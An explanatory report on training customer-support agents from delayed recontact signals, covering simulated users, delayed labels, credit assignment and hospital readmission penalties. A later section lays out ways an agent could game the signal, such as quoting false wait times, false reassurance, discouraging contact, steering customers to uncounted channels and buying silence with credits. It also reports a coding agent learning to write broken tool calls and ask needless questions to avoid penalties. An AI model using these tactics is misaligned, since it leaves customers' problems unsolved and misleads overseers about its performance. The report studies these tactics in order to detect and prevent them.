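With a simulator, a company can again get the group of replies that GRPO needs. It takes a real conversation up to some point, generates several replies, has another model play the customer after each one, and predicts the later outcome. Even assistants that learn only from the user's next message need something similar. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to anticipate how users will react to its drafts. The user responds only to the draft shown, so the researchers ask a simulated user how it would have responded to the discarded ones.

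The most relevant test of simulated long-term outcomes comes from mental-health support. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) study a chatbot for which a user's return is a good outcome. They replayed 1,500 real conversation openings with a simulated user, and a separate model predicted from each dialogue whether the user would return. They then compared the simulated and real results for 43 pairs of strategies from 16 live experiments. Where both showed a significant change, the two agreed on its direction in 86% of pairs. That is accurate enough to discard weak strategies, but the researchers still confirm the direction in a live test.

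When Zhu and colleagues had a model choose among candidate replies by the predicted chance that the user would return days later, the chosen reply had a typical advantage of 0.010, compared with 0.140 for a weighted mix of signals that also covered users' immediate reactions. They ran GRPO on this predicted mix, not on real returns. The same may well be true of recontact, since one reply among several in a chat can only slightly change the customer's later decision.

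Simulated customers are also too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shop tasks, and gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators tended to give all the details at once, and when something went wrong they politely tried another approach, whereas people complained. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer.

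The simulators lack impatience and frustration. This matters more for recontact than for task success, because these traits are a large part of what makes a person write again or give up. A simulator would also have to decide whether the parcel arrived. Some simulators avoid the question. In *RehearsalBench*, for example, the type of call sets the probability that an answered call leads to a repeat contact. That is useful for planning staff numbers, but every reply to a given type of call would get the same expected score.

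### What an adjustment can hide

Some of the best predictors of recontact are consequences of what the agent did, so adding them to the baseline removes part of the agent's effect.

Suppose a curt reply leaves 50% of customers angry and a clear one leaves 10% angry. Angry customers write again 60% of the time and calm ones 20% of the time. The curt reply leads to recontact in 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% of cases, and the clear one in 24%. If the baseline includes the customer's mood at the end of the chat, it predicts 60% for angry customers and 20% for calm ones, whichever reply they got. Both replies then have an average advantage of zero, so training doesn't favor the clear reply even though it lowers recontact by 16 percentage points.

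Karampatziakis and colleagues faced a similar choice when they predicted customers' missing answers about whether the bot had solved their problem. A request for a human would have predicted the answer well, but they call this feature "causally dubious" because a bad experience is thought to cause the request. They used other features, such as whether the customer clicked "None of the above".

Leaving out conversations can also distort the comparison between versions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a treatment that saves more weak patients. Its survivors include people who would otherwise have died, so comparing only survivors makes the treatment look bad. Handoffs can have the same effect. For example, out of 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones, the old version might hand off all the hard ones and the new version only half. Suppose recontact is 10% on easy requests for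 both versions, 30% on the hard requests the new version keeps, and 40% on those handed to operators. Among chats without a handoff, the rate is 10% for the old version and 15% for the new one. Over all 100 requests, the new version is better, with 20% recontact compared with 22%.

The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises against adjusting for anything that the treatment could have changed, and warns that some earlier variables can introduce bias too. In support, the line between the two is sometimes subtle:

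| Variable | Use it in the baseline? |
|---|---|
| Issue type, judged from the customer's first message | Yes |
| Issue type, judged from the finished transcript | No. An agent that wrongly says a parcel is lost can turn a delivery question into a refund claim |
| Customer's number of contacts in the three months before | Yes |
| Regional outage after the chat | Yes |
| Late parcel | Only if the agent couldn't affect the delivery |
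| Operator next in the queue when the chat began | Yes, if the queue ignores what the agent does |
| Effort of the operator who took over | No. It may depend on the state in which the agent left the customer |
| Length of the chat, or whether a handoff took place | No |

The two rows about operators show that a company can adjust for only some of the effects of human work. It can adjust for a weak operator being on duty by chance, as Alice's coach could for Megan. But if it adjusts for an operator giving up on an angry customer, it also excuses the agent that made the customer angry.

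## Delayed, sparse and noisy labels

Even if a company could adjust for every outside cause, recontact would still be a hard label to train on. It arrives days after the conversation, carries little information, and covers one or more whole conversations, so it doesn't show which action caused it. These problems need different remedies. Waiting longer makes late labels complete but no more informative. Collecting more conversations averages out noise, though each label still arrives just as late. Neither helps identify the reply that made the customer write again.

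### Silence so far

A conversation that ended two days ago without a recontact does not have a final label yet. Let p be the share of conversations that eventually lead to a recontact, and F(e) the share of those recontacts that happen within e days of the conversation.

Take 1,000 conversations with p = 40%, and suppose that 60% of the recontacts arrive within two days. In the end 400 customers will come back, and 240 of them already have. Of the 760 conversations that are still quiet, 160 will fail later, so the chance that a quiet one fails is 160 / 760, or 21%. In general:

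chance that a quiet conversation still fails = p × (1 − F(e)) / (1 − p × F(e))

The numerator is the share of customers who will return but haven't yet, and the denominator is the share of all customers who haven't returned so far.

How long to wait before counting a conversation as a success depends heavily on the type of issue. Suppose 10% of password requests lead to a recontact, and 95% of those recontacts come within three days because customers soon notice that they can't log in. A password conversation with no recontact in the first three days then has a 0.6% chance of one later. If 40% of refund requests lead to a recontact and only 30% of those come within three days, the same chance for a refund conversation is 32%. A company that counts both as successes on day 3 will reward many bad answers about refunds.

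### Methods from online advertising

Advertisers have the same problem, because a click on an advertisement may lead to a purchase weeks later. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) fits two models together, one to predict whether a click will lead to a purchase and the other to predict how long the purchase will take. If a click has not yet led to a purchase, the method treats it as a failure when it is old compared with the predicted delay, and gives it little or no influence when it is too early to tell.

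Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, describe a simpler correction. They fit a model that treats every pending case as final, which makes the estimated rate too low, and then divide that rate by the share of outcomes that have had time to arrive. In the example, the company sees a recontact rate of 24% after two days. By then 60% of recontacts have arrived, so the true rate is 24% / 0.6 = 40%.

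Both corrections depend on knowing how the delays are distributed. Chapelle assumed an exponential distribution. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) notes that real delays often rise and fall periodically, so its method learns the shape from the data. The method alternates between computing the chance that each pending case will still convert, using the formula above, and refitting both models with those chances as weights. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays also differ between advertisers and change over time.

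Support delays are probably just as irregular, as the 96-hour status updates in Stoianov and colleagues' bank test suggest.

Advertising systems that update continuously can't wait for complete labels. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes a common workaround, in which the system labels every click a failure at once and adds a second copy, labelled a success, if a purchase follows. The extra copies change the proportions of successes and failures in the data, so later methods weight each copy to correct for this. For recontact the labels are reversed, because no further contact is the good outcome. The table shows several of these approaches applied to the 1,000 conversations.

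| What the company does | Recontacts / records | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labels after two days and never corrects | 240 / 1,000 | 24% |
| Records a success at once, adds a copy for each recontact | 400 / 1,400 | 29% |
| Labels after two days, adds a copy for each later recontact | 400 / 1,160 | 34% |
| The same, with weights of 1.16 for recontacts and 0.92 for quiet records | 464 / 1,160 | 40% |
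| Waits until every recontact has arrived | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |

The weights come from *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026). A recontact gets a weight of 1 + pd and a quiet record gets (1 − p)(1 + pd) / (1 − p + pd), where d is the share of recontacts that arrive too late for the early label, here 40%. Other methods refine this weighting. *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) also adds a copy of each confirmed failure, and *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* (2022) first estimates which apparent failures are false.

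Luo and colleagues also measured how much waiting for labels hurts predictions. They used records from the Taobao app, where a click may lead to a purchase and later a refund, and predicted which clicks would lead to a purchase that the customer kept. Their score is the chance that the model ranks a kept purchase above another click. A model that never updated scored 0.735, and a hypothetical one that got every label without delay scored 0.764. Daily updates on complete labels achieved less than half of that possible gain, scoring 0.748, while continuous updates on corrected early labels scored 0.759.

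That result may not carry over to support, because purchases on Taobao vary from hour to hour and support problems probably change more slowly. Researchers have also done less work on delayed amounts, such as the refund error. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) reports that nearly all existing studies cover yes-or-no outcomes.

A more serious difference is that a support agent can change the delay. Suppose two versions both have an eventual recontact rate of 40%, but one of them tells customers to wait a few days. After two days, 60% of the recontacts have arrived for the ordinary version and 45% for the other, so the observed rates are 24% and 18%. Dividing both by 0.6 to correct for the delay gives 40% and 30%, and the company would wrongly conclude that the version that postpones contact is better. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed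 Binary Feedback* (2022) models the eventual outcome and the delay separately while an experiment is running. A support company would have to do the same for each version, which it can't do reliably until some of that version's conversations are old enough to show late recontacts.

### What an unfinished label is worth

A company can use the formula to give a provisional reward. A quiet conversation with a 21% chance of failing would earn 0.79 instead of 1, and a recontact would earn 0. The average over the 1,000 conversations is 0.76 × 0.79 = 0.60, which is correct, but the differences between replies shrink. If one reply leads to recontact in 50% of cases and another in 30%, their true rewards differ by 0.20, but their provisional rewards after two days differ by only 0.09.

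*Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) measures this loss by the share of the final label's information that an observation provides. In the example, the share is 42% when 60% of recontacts have arrived and 78% when 90% have. The number of conversations needed is roughly inversely proportional to this share, so learning from the two-day labels would take about 2.4 times as many conversations as learning from finished ones, and learning from the later labels about 1.3 times as many. With delays that average two days, going from 60% to 90% takes another 2.8 days.

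This is only a rough guide, because Gaikwad studies programs that classify cases, not agents that choose replies, and proves that the bounds match only for a special family of cases. Still, the paper finds that a moderate window can beat immediate labels when the time for collecting data is fixed. This fits customer support well, because on day 0 every unsolved issue without an immediate complaint looks like a success.

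Gaikwad also considers paying to complete some labels early. A support company could do this by phoning customers. By calling on day 2, the company can often learn whether the problem is solved, which is what it wants to know, even though it can't learn whether the customer will write again on day 5.

### Old labels for a new agent

By the time the label is complete, the agent has usually changed. Jackson and colleagues release a new version of their coding agent as often as every five hours. At that pace, they would release about 33 versions before a seven-day window closed. The data would no longer be on-policy, so the advantages computed from it would be wrong even with accurate labels.

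In the missing-parcel example from the previous section, checking the courier's record earns an average reward of 0.6 and asking the customer to wait earns 0.4. The old version checked for 20% of customers, so its average reward was 0.44 and checking had an advantage of 0.16. By the time these labels are complete, the current version already checks for 80% of customers, so its average reward is 0.56 and the advantage of checking is only 0.04. Training on the old advantages would push the agent towards checking four times too strongly, when it already checks for most customers. Jackson and colleagues warn about this effect, saying that off-policy training makes a behaviour more likely to grow past the point where it helps.

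Reweighting the old conversations corrects this in principle, but the weights become unusable for long replies. A simpler solution is to keep one version in service until its labels are complete. If the company collects conversations for a week and then waits seven days, it can update the agent about 26 times a year. That may be tolerable for a large yearly improvement, but it is very slow for a method that relies on many small updates.

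*Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a late label would have changed a trained model's parameters, then adjusts the parameters directly instead of retraining. A support company could in theory reward an agent when the customer is silent on day 1, then undo the reward's effect on the model if the customer writes on day 3. The method has worked for models that predict purchases, but it is unclear whether it would work for a large language model that has had many other updates in the meantime.

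### One bit per conversation

Nearly every conversation gets a recontact label, but the label is a single yes or no for the whole conversation. It carries at most one bit of information, and much of that reflects something other than the agent's work.

In the example of 100 customers, a recontact raises the chance that the issue is unsolved from 30% to 75%, and silence lowers it to 16%. On average, the recontact label removes only 0.21 of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the issue was solved.

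Detecting a modest improvement, such as a fall from 30% to 28%, therefore takes 16 × 0.29 × 0.71 / 0.02² ≈ 8,200 conversations per version, by the rule of thumb in the previous section.

The sample has to be this large partly because the company measures recontact instead of resolution. If customers write again at the rates in the example, a fall in recontact from 30% to 28% means that the agent resolves about 62% of issues instead of 58%. A company that could observe resolution directly would need only about 2,500 conversations per version to detect that improvement.

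Training has to detect much finer differences, between replies as well as between versions. Suppose customers contact support again 28% of the time after one explanation of a late parcel and 30% of the time after another. With 1,000 conversations for each explanation, the standard error of the difference is about two points, as large as the difference. The better explanation would look worse about one time in six, and training would then reinforce the wrong one. If an explanation comes up in only one conversation in a hundred, the company needs 100,000 conversations to get 1,000 examples of it.

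### A test with 1,300 customers per version

Airbnb ran into this problem in early 2026, when it tested a new version of its support assistant, described in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In the old version, one large model decided what to do and wrote the reply. In the new version, a large model decides which records to look up, which action to offer and when to hand off, and a smaller model writes the text. The developers trained the models on judgements of the models' replies, not on later contacts.

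The first stage of the live test randomly assigned 1,328 users to the old version and 1,346 to the new one. The share of replies offering to connect the user to a human clearly fell, from 9.56% to 2.49%. The share of replies that routed users to a human at their request also fell, from 5.60% to 3.08%. Contact rates moved in the hoped-for direction, but chance could explain the change. The self-solve rate, presumably the share of users who settled their issue without a human, rose by 5.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to +12.

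With about 1,300 users per version and a rate near 30%, a test can reliably detect only changes of about five percentage points or more. Zhao and colleagues sensibly treated the early self-solve result as inconclusive. In the full test, with about 139,000 sessions per version, the self-solve rate rose by about 1.8 points, a highly significant result. The early estimate was almost three times as large. A company that used such estimates as rewards would often reinforce chance results, and the largest rewards would tend to be the most exaggerated.

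The test also shows why developers may prefer signals from the conversation itself. A small sample was enough to show that the assistant was offering human help less often. But that signal measured only the assistant's behaviour, and the share of users who reached a human barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%.

### Which contact to charge

Several agents can handle an issue before the customer writes again. Suppose a customer's broadband keeps dropping. On Monday a bot takes the details and books a call. On Wednesday a human operator phones and sends a new router. On Friday the customer writes again about the same fault. The company can attribute this repeat contact to the bot, to the operator or to both, but each rule is wrong in some cases.

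| What went wrong | Charge the first contact | Charge the last contact | Charge both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot recorded the wrong address, so the router never arrived | Correct | Blames the operator, not the bot | Also blames the operator |
| The bot's notes were right, but the operator sent the wrong router | Blames the bot, not the operator | Correct | Also blames the bot |
| The bot left out a failed repair, and the operator didn't ask about one | Misses the operator | Misses the bot | Correct |

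When training the bot, it seems best to give it the full penalty for every recontact, even those the operator caused. Suppose 200 of 1,000 booked calls lead to a recontact, 80 because of the bot and 120 because of the operator. The bot is then penalized 120 times for the operator's errors. If operators make those errors equally often whatever the bot writes, these penalties fall equally on good and bad notes, so they add noise but don't change which notes training favours.

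Penalizing only the last contact is much worse, because the bot would never get a penalty after a booked call and couldn't learn to take better notes. Splitting the penalty equally would still rank good notes above bad ones, but the bot's penalty for a failure would be half as large after a handoff as without one, so training would favour handoffs.

Penalizing both the bot and the operator in full counts one recontact twice. This would distort a report on how many customers came back, but it does no harm in training, because the bot's reward and the operator's score don't have to add up to a fixed total. There is a stronger case for excluding the bot's mistakes from the operator's score, since the operator's pay or job may depend on it.

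The window can also change the rule by accident. With a three-day window, Friday's contact falls outside the window for Monday's chat but inside the one for Wednesday's call, so a company that meant to count it against both the bot and the operator would count it only against the operator. Starting the bot's window after the booked call avoids this. If the customer had made Wednesday's call unprompted, the call would have counted as a recontact, and the bot's chat would already have failed on Wednesday.

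### Spreading credit over turns

Even if every reply in a conversation gets the same reward, training can eventually favor useful lookups over false promises, because the lookups also appear in successful conversations and the false promises appear mostly in failed ones. But the noise makes learning slow.

Return decomposition tries to do better by dividing the final reward, also called the return, among the steps that led to it. The best-known version is RUDDER, by Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*. Applied to support, it would work as follows:

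1. Collect conversations whose outcomes are complete.
2. Train a second model to predict the final outcome from the conversation so far, at every step.
3. Give each step the change in the prediction that it caused.
4. Add a correction at the end, equal to the actual outcome minus the last prediction.
5. Train the agent on these smaller rewards.

In the following chat about a missing parcel, the reward is 1 if the customer does not contact support again and 0 if they do. The customer writes again two days later.

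| Step | Predicted chance of no recontact | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer reports a missing parcel | 0.50 | 0.50 (starting level) |
| Agent asks for the order number | 0.50 | 0 |
| Agent looks up the record, which shows the parcel as lost | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| Agent says the parcel will arrive tomorrow | 0.30 | −0.35 |
| Agent apologises for the wait and closes the chat | 0.30 | 0 |
| Customer writes again | Outcome: 0 | −0.30 (correction) |

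The credits add up to 0.50 + 0.15 − 0.35 − 0.30 = 0, the actual reward. Because the total for every conversation is unchanged, Arjona-Medina and colleagues can prove that the best policy is unchanged too, even if the predictions are poor. Good predictions only make learning faster. The proof depends on the correction, so a developer who dropped it to reduce noise would be training the agent on the predictor's estimates instead of the actual rewards.

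In this theory, delay is the number of steps between an action and its reward, not the number of days. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates one standard method needs grows exponentially with this delay. Long conversations and issues with many contacts increase the delay, but a quiet week after a chat doesn't, because the agent takes no actions during it.

The evidence for RUDDER comes from games. The method learned faster than the standard one on 32 of 52 Atari games and more slowly on the other 20, and the gains were clearest where rewards came late. In *Bowling*, for example, it gave credit to the moves that steered the ball. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the method has trouble with very long sequences and can create false rewards.

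They also describe a problem that would be common in support. A later event can explain the outcome so well that the predictor ignores the action that led to it. Suppose an agent gives confusing instructions, the customer replies angrily, and the prediction drops only after that reply. If the company reads the prediction just after each of the agent's messages, the drop counts against the agent's next message, which may be a good one. Reading it after each customer reply attributes the drop to the instructions.

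Other methods learn the credits directly by fitting a score for each step so that the scores in a conversation add up to its outcome. Suppose 80% of customers don't contact support again when the agent looks up the record and answers honestly, 60% when it answers honestly without a lookup, and 40% when it looks up the record and makes a false promise. The fitted scores are 0.2 for a lookup, 0.6 for an honest answer and 0.2 for a false promise. The weakness of these methods is that they assume the scores add up, but a lookup is worthless if the agent ignores the result.

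*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) compares these methods with cruder ones, such as dividing the outcome equally among the steps or fitting it using a random sample of steps. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) uses the random-sample method on conversations rated only once, at the end, because fitting every turn of a long conversation takes too much computation.

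### Asking a language model to divide the score

A language model can also divide the score without learning from past outcomes. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) tests this on 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, about half an hour long on average. Afterwards, participants rated how positive they had felt. The method has three steps:

1. A language model, o3-mini, reads the transcript and the final rating. Its instructions are to divide the rating among one speaker's remarks, with positive, negative or zero scores that add up to the total.
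2. A smaller model learns to predict these scores from the text alone.
3. The smaller model's scores serve as rewards for training a chatbot.

Crowd workers then compared replies. On conversations of the same kind, the trained chatbot did significantly better than the untrained one on six of nine criteria. On a separate set of short written dialogues, it did not do significantly better on any. A version that also used descriptions of the listener's voice and face did better there, but support chats have no such cues. The researchers trained each version only once and report that small changes in the instructions can greatly change the scores.

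The language model's scores matched the totals much better than RUDDER's, with a mean squared error of 25 compared with 286. RUDDER did worse on this data than simply guessing the average rating, which gave an error of 245. But a low error shows only that the scores add up to about the right total, which they could do even if the low score went to the wrong remark.

Requiring scores to add up is risky when the outcome is a recontact. Suppose an agent correctly says that a parcel is on its way and the courier then loses it. If the scores must total −1, the language model has to give at least one reply a negative score, although none was wrong. RUDDER would handle this case better because its prediction would stay high after a correct answer, and most of the loss would go into the correction at the end. A company using a language model could copy this by adding an entry for causes outside the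 conversation and giving the model the courier's record.

The same subtraction could divide credit between contacts. In the broadband case, suppose the predicted chance of no recontact is 60% before Monday's chat, 50% after it and 80% after Wednesday's call. The bot gets −0.10 and the operator +0.30, and the correction after Friday's recontact is −0.80. The correction could be that large because the new router was faulty or because the predictor overlooked a mistake in the call. To train such a predictor, a company would need thousands of finished issues, with the calls transcribed and matched to the chats.

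## How an agent could game a delayed signal

Gaming biases a delayed signal in the agent's favour, while delay, noise and outside causes blur it without systematically favouring the agent. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so if an agent can keep customers from writing again without solving their problems, it may learn to do that instead. Delayed signals are usually defended as harder to game than ratings or closure.

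### What "harder to game" means

The **gaming effort** of a signal is the effort an agent needs, using only the actions it has, to move the signal by a given amount without improving the result the signal stands for. One signal is harder to game than another if its gaming effort is higher for the same agent.

A language model can lie with no more effort than telling the truth. Training is less likely to teach it a behaviour if the reward subtracts something for that behaviour, such as the price of a voucher, or if the model rarely produces it, which leaves little to reinforce. The ways an agent can game the signal also depend on what it is able to do. An agent that only reads records can't pay customers to stay quiet, but Keeta's agent could, because it issues compensation itself.

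By this definition, star ratings are very cheap to game, since one sentence promising a refund can be enough. Recontact makes that lie more expensive, because some customers notice the missing money and write again. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues supports this. But a false promise is only one way to game a signal. The general claim rests on three premises:

1. The signal comes from outside the transcript.
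2. The agent can move it only by solving the problem.
3. Training will not find the other routes.

The signal comes mostly from outside the transcript. The customer decides whether to write again, and the payment system records whether the money went out. The exception is deciding whether two contacts concern the same issue. If a model does this by comparing transcripts, its judgement depends partly on text the agent wrote. An agent that ends a chat about a missing parcel by confirming the delivery address at length could make it look like a chat about an address, so that a second contact about the parcel isn't counted as a repeat.

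It is false that only a solution can move the signal. In the formula for the repeat-contact rate, a is the share of unsolved issues that lead to a recontact. That share is itself a product:

a = r × f × c

Here r is the share of customers with an unsolved issue who ever write again, f is the share of those who write again within the window, and c is the share of those contacts that the company links to the first conversation. An agent can lower the measured rate by lowering r, f or c, without solving any more issues.

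### "Allow ten working days"

Suppose a company counts repeat contacts within seven days, and 1,000 customers ask about a refund that hasn't arrived. The agent gets 500 of the refunds paid, and those customers don't write again. One version of the agent tells the other 500 that it is looking into the problem. Another version solves just as many cases but tells the unpaid customers to "allow ten working days", although refunds normally take three days. Ten working days is two calendar weeks, so the wait runs past the seven-day window.

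| | "We are looking into it" | "Allow ten working days" |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds paid | 500 | 500 |
| Recontacts on days 1–7 | 300 | 180 |
| Recontacts on days 8–21 | 15 | 135 |
| Recontact rate, seven-day window | 30% | 18% |
| Recontact rate, 21-day window | 31.5% | 31.5% |

The new sentence lowers f from 95% to 57% and changes nothing else. To reach 18% by solving more cases, the first version would need to solve 200 of the remaining 500, because 60% of the other 300 customers would still return within a week. If the agent earns a reward of 1 for each customer who doesn't return in that time, the sentence is worth as much to it as 200 extra solutions. The sentence is also cheap by the definition above, since human operators write similar ones every day and the model has presumably seen many of them.

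An agent can delay repeat contacts until after the measurement window closes by telling customers to wait, but sometimes the wait is real. A customer whose bank needs ten working days to process a refund is better off knowing, so the company shouldn't penalize every mention of a wait. It can compare the waits the agent quotes with the refund times in its own records, and follow a random sample of conversations for three or four weeks. It can also plot repeat contacts by day. These should tail off smoothly, so a bump after the window closes suggests that the agent is postponing them.

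An agent can postpone repeat contacts without being trained to, as the new agent's shrinking advantage in Stoianov and colleagues' bank test suggests. Some billing rules limit the benefit of postponement. Intercom, for example, cancels the charge when a customer returns late to the same conversation.

### Other ways to lower the count

| Route | What the agent does | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraging contact | Says that a new message will send the customer to the back of the queue | Ask a random sample of quiet customers whether the problem is solved |
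| False reassurance | Says the money has gone out, so the customer stops looking for it | Compare the agent's claims with the records, then look for the payment on the promised date |
| Steering to an uncounted channel | Recommends phoning for faster help, when the company can't link calls to chats | Link contacts across channels, and track how often each version recommends another one |
| Leaving the scored group | Hands off the customers most likely to return, if the company scores only chats without a handoff | Score every conversation the agent began, including handoffs |
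| Buying silence | Offers a credit instead of a repair | Check whether the fault is gone |

Discouragement and false reassurance both lower r and are the hardest to detect because they produce silent failures. The company can check false reassurance against its records, but discouragement often contains no checkable claim, so the survey is the main defence against it.

Steering customers to the phone lowers c. If half of the 300 returning customers in the refund example phone instead, and the company can link only 60% of those calls to the earlier chat, it counts 150 + 90 = 240 recontacts, and the measured rate falls from 30% to 24%. A customer who phones may well get better help, so recommending a call is not wrong in itself. It becomes a warning sign when one version of the agent recommends calling much more often than another on the same kind of request.

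An agent can learn to keep customers quiet without fixing their problem, so the company also needs to check the fault itself. Suppose a customer's broadband drops every evening. An engineer's visit costs $80, and 90% of customers who get one don't contact support again within a week. A $15 credit with an apology keeps 75% from contacting support again, although the line still drops. If the reward is 1 for no repeat contact and 0 otherwise, the visit averages 0.90 and the credit 0.75, so the agent learns to send engineers. If the company tries to discourage vouchers by subtracting 0.01 for every dollar spent, the visit averages 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 and the credit 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60, so the agent learns to offer the credit instead. Checking the line over several evenings would show that the fault remains.

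### Hospitals and the 30-day window

The best-studied penalties for repeat visits within a set period are those on American hospitals. Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, cuts payments by up to 3% to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. Congress created this Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010, and the penalties began in October 2012. They first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and Medicare has since adopted a measure for sepsis, according to the American Hospital Association.

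Like a support company that counts only chats, Medicare's hospital readmission programme misses some returns, because it counts a return only if a hospital formally admits the patient again. It leaves out patients who spend a night in a hospital bed "under observation", which Medicare treats as outpatient care, and patients whom the emergency department treats and sends home. *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,633 returns within 30 days at a Milwaukee hospital network. Emergency visits made up 19.8% and observation stays 7.5%, so the official measure missed more than a quarter.

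*Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) analysed 8.9 million hospital stays and calculated the 30-day return rate with and without observation stays included. It compared the rates before the programme and after penalties began to check whether readmissions had really fallen.

| Change in return rate, in points | Conditions with penalties | Other conditions | Difference |
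|---|---|---|---|
| Official count | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
| Counting observation stays | −0.66 | −0.76 | +0.10 (not significant) |

On the official count, hospital returns fell significantly more for the conditions with penalties. When the researchers included observation stays, the fall was less than half as large, and the difference between conditions with and without penalties disappeared. This was partly because observation stays also replaced some first admissions, so the calculation left out any later returns by those patients.

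In *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023) reject the idea that hospitals relabelled patients to avoid penalties, although all six also worked on the earlier study. They found that observation stays grew at nearly the same rate whether or not a condition carried penalties. After penalties began, the growth rates differed by only 0.02 percentage points a month. Recording a patient as under observation can cut what the hospital earns for that patient by more than 75%, while the average penalty in 2018 was 0.64% of a hospital's Medicare patient revenue. Wright and colleagues think a likelier cause of the rise is that Medicare's auditors were challenging payments for short admissions.

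I think relabelling was an expensive way for hospitals to avoid a small penalty, but a chat agent loses nothing by steering a customer to the phone. The hospital data also show that an uncounted category can distort a measure even if few people are trying to exploit it.

Albritton, Belnap and Savitz (2017), in *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, looked for gaming around the 30-day cutoff. If hospitals were keeping returning patients under observation to avoid readmissions that count, observation stays should be longer just before day 30 than just after it. Across 19,815 stays by heart-failure patients, they found no such difference. At hospitals that had avoided penalties, stays before the cutoff were about an hour longer, but the result didn't hold up in other statistical models. They also found no bunching of returns on either side of day 30. This is unsurprising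 because a hospital has little control over when a patient falls ill, but a chat agent can suggest when a customer should write again.

Other uncounted returns are harder to interpret. OR Manager summarizes a national study in which emergency visits and observation stays after discharge rose by more than readmissions fell. But MedPAC (2018), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, judged that emergency visits had grown broadly, not mainly among recently discharged patients. *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies* reports more readmissions to a different hospital and suggests that hospitals may be discouraging patients from returning.

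The motive for that is weak because, as *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies* also explains, Medicare penalizes the first hospital wherever the patient goes.

*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) compared hospitals with stronger and weaker incentives. Hospitals' responses to the readmission penalty explain two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, with better care accounting for about half, and deaths from heart attacks fell. An earlier version of the paper identifies the other mechanism as a change in which patients hospitals admit.

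*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) covers 8.3 million hospital stays. After penalties began, deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster than the earlier trend, by 0.25 percentage points for heart failure and 0.40 for pneumonia. The rise was mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed. But deaths within 45 days of the first admission did not rise significantly.

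Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, fitted monthly trends to similar data and found no significant change in deaths after discharge when Medicare announced the programme or began the penalties. Deaths after heart failure had been rising since 2007. Both studies found that these deaths rose somewhat faster after the announcement, though in Khera and colleagues' data this could be chance. The two studies' estimates for pneumonia have opposite signs. It is unclear from this evidence whether the penalties caused additional deaths.

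Researchers could at least look for harm among patients who never came back, because death records cover nearly everyone. A support company has no such record of customers who don't contact it again unless it checks on them.

### A coding model trained on its users

The most direct evidence on whether agents learn these routes in training comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI agent called Composer. Jackson and colleagues describe how the company trains Composer on live use. It collects billions of tokens from people working with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates the model. At the end of each five-hour cycle, it tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

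Part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes. In live comparisons, training increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages, the closest equivalent to a repeat contact, by 3.13%.

Composer also learned two hacks during training. In one, it took advantage of how Cursor handled tool calls, which Composer needs to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by writing a broken call when it was likely to fail at the task. This probably happened because training made attempts with valid calls less likely on hard tasks, where they often failed, but did not penalize broken calls, so their share grew. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. A support company that leaves handoffs out of its scores would create the same incentive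 for its agent to hand off cases it is likely to fail.

Composer's other hack was to ask needless clarifying questions. It got no penalty for code it didn't write, so asking a question was safer than making a risky edit, and this stayed true however few edits it made. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward to stabilize it. Fin's billing rule for unanswered clarifying questions guards against a similar trick.

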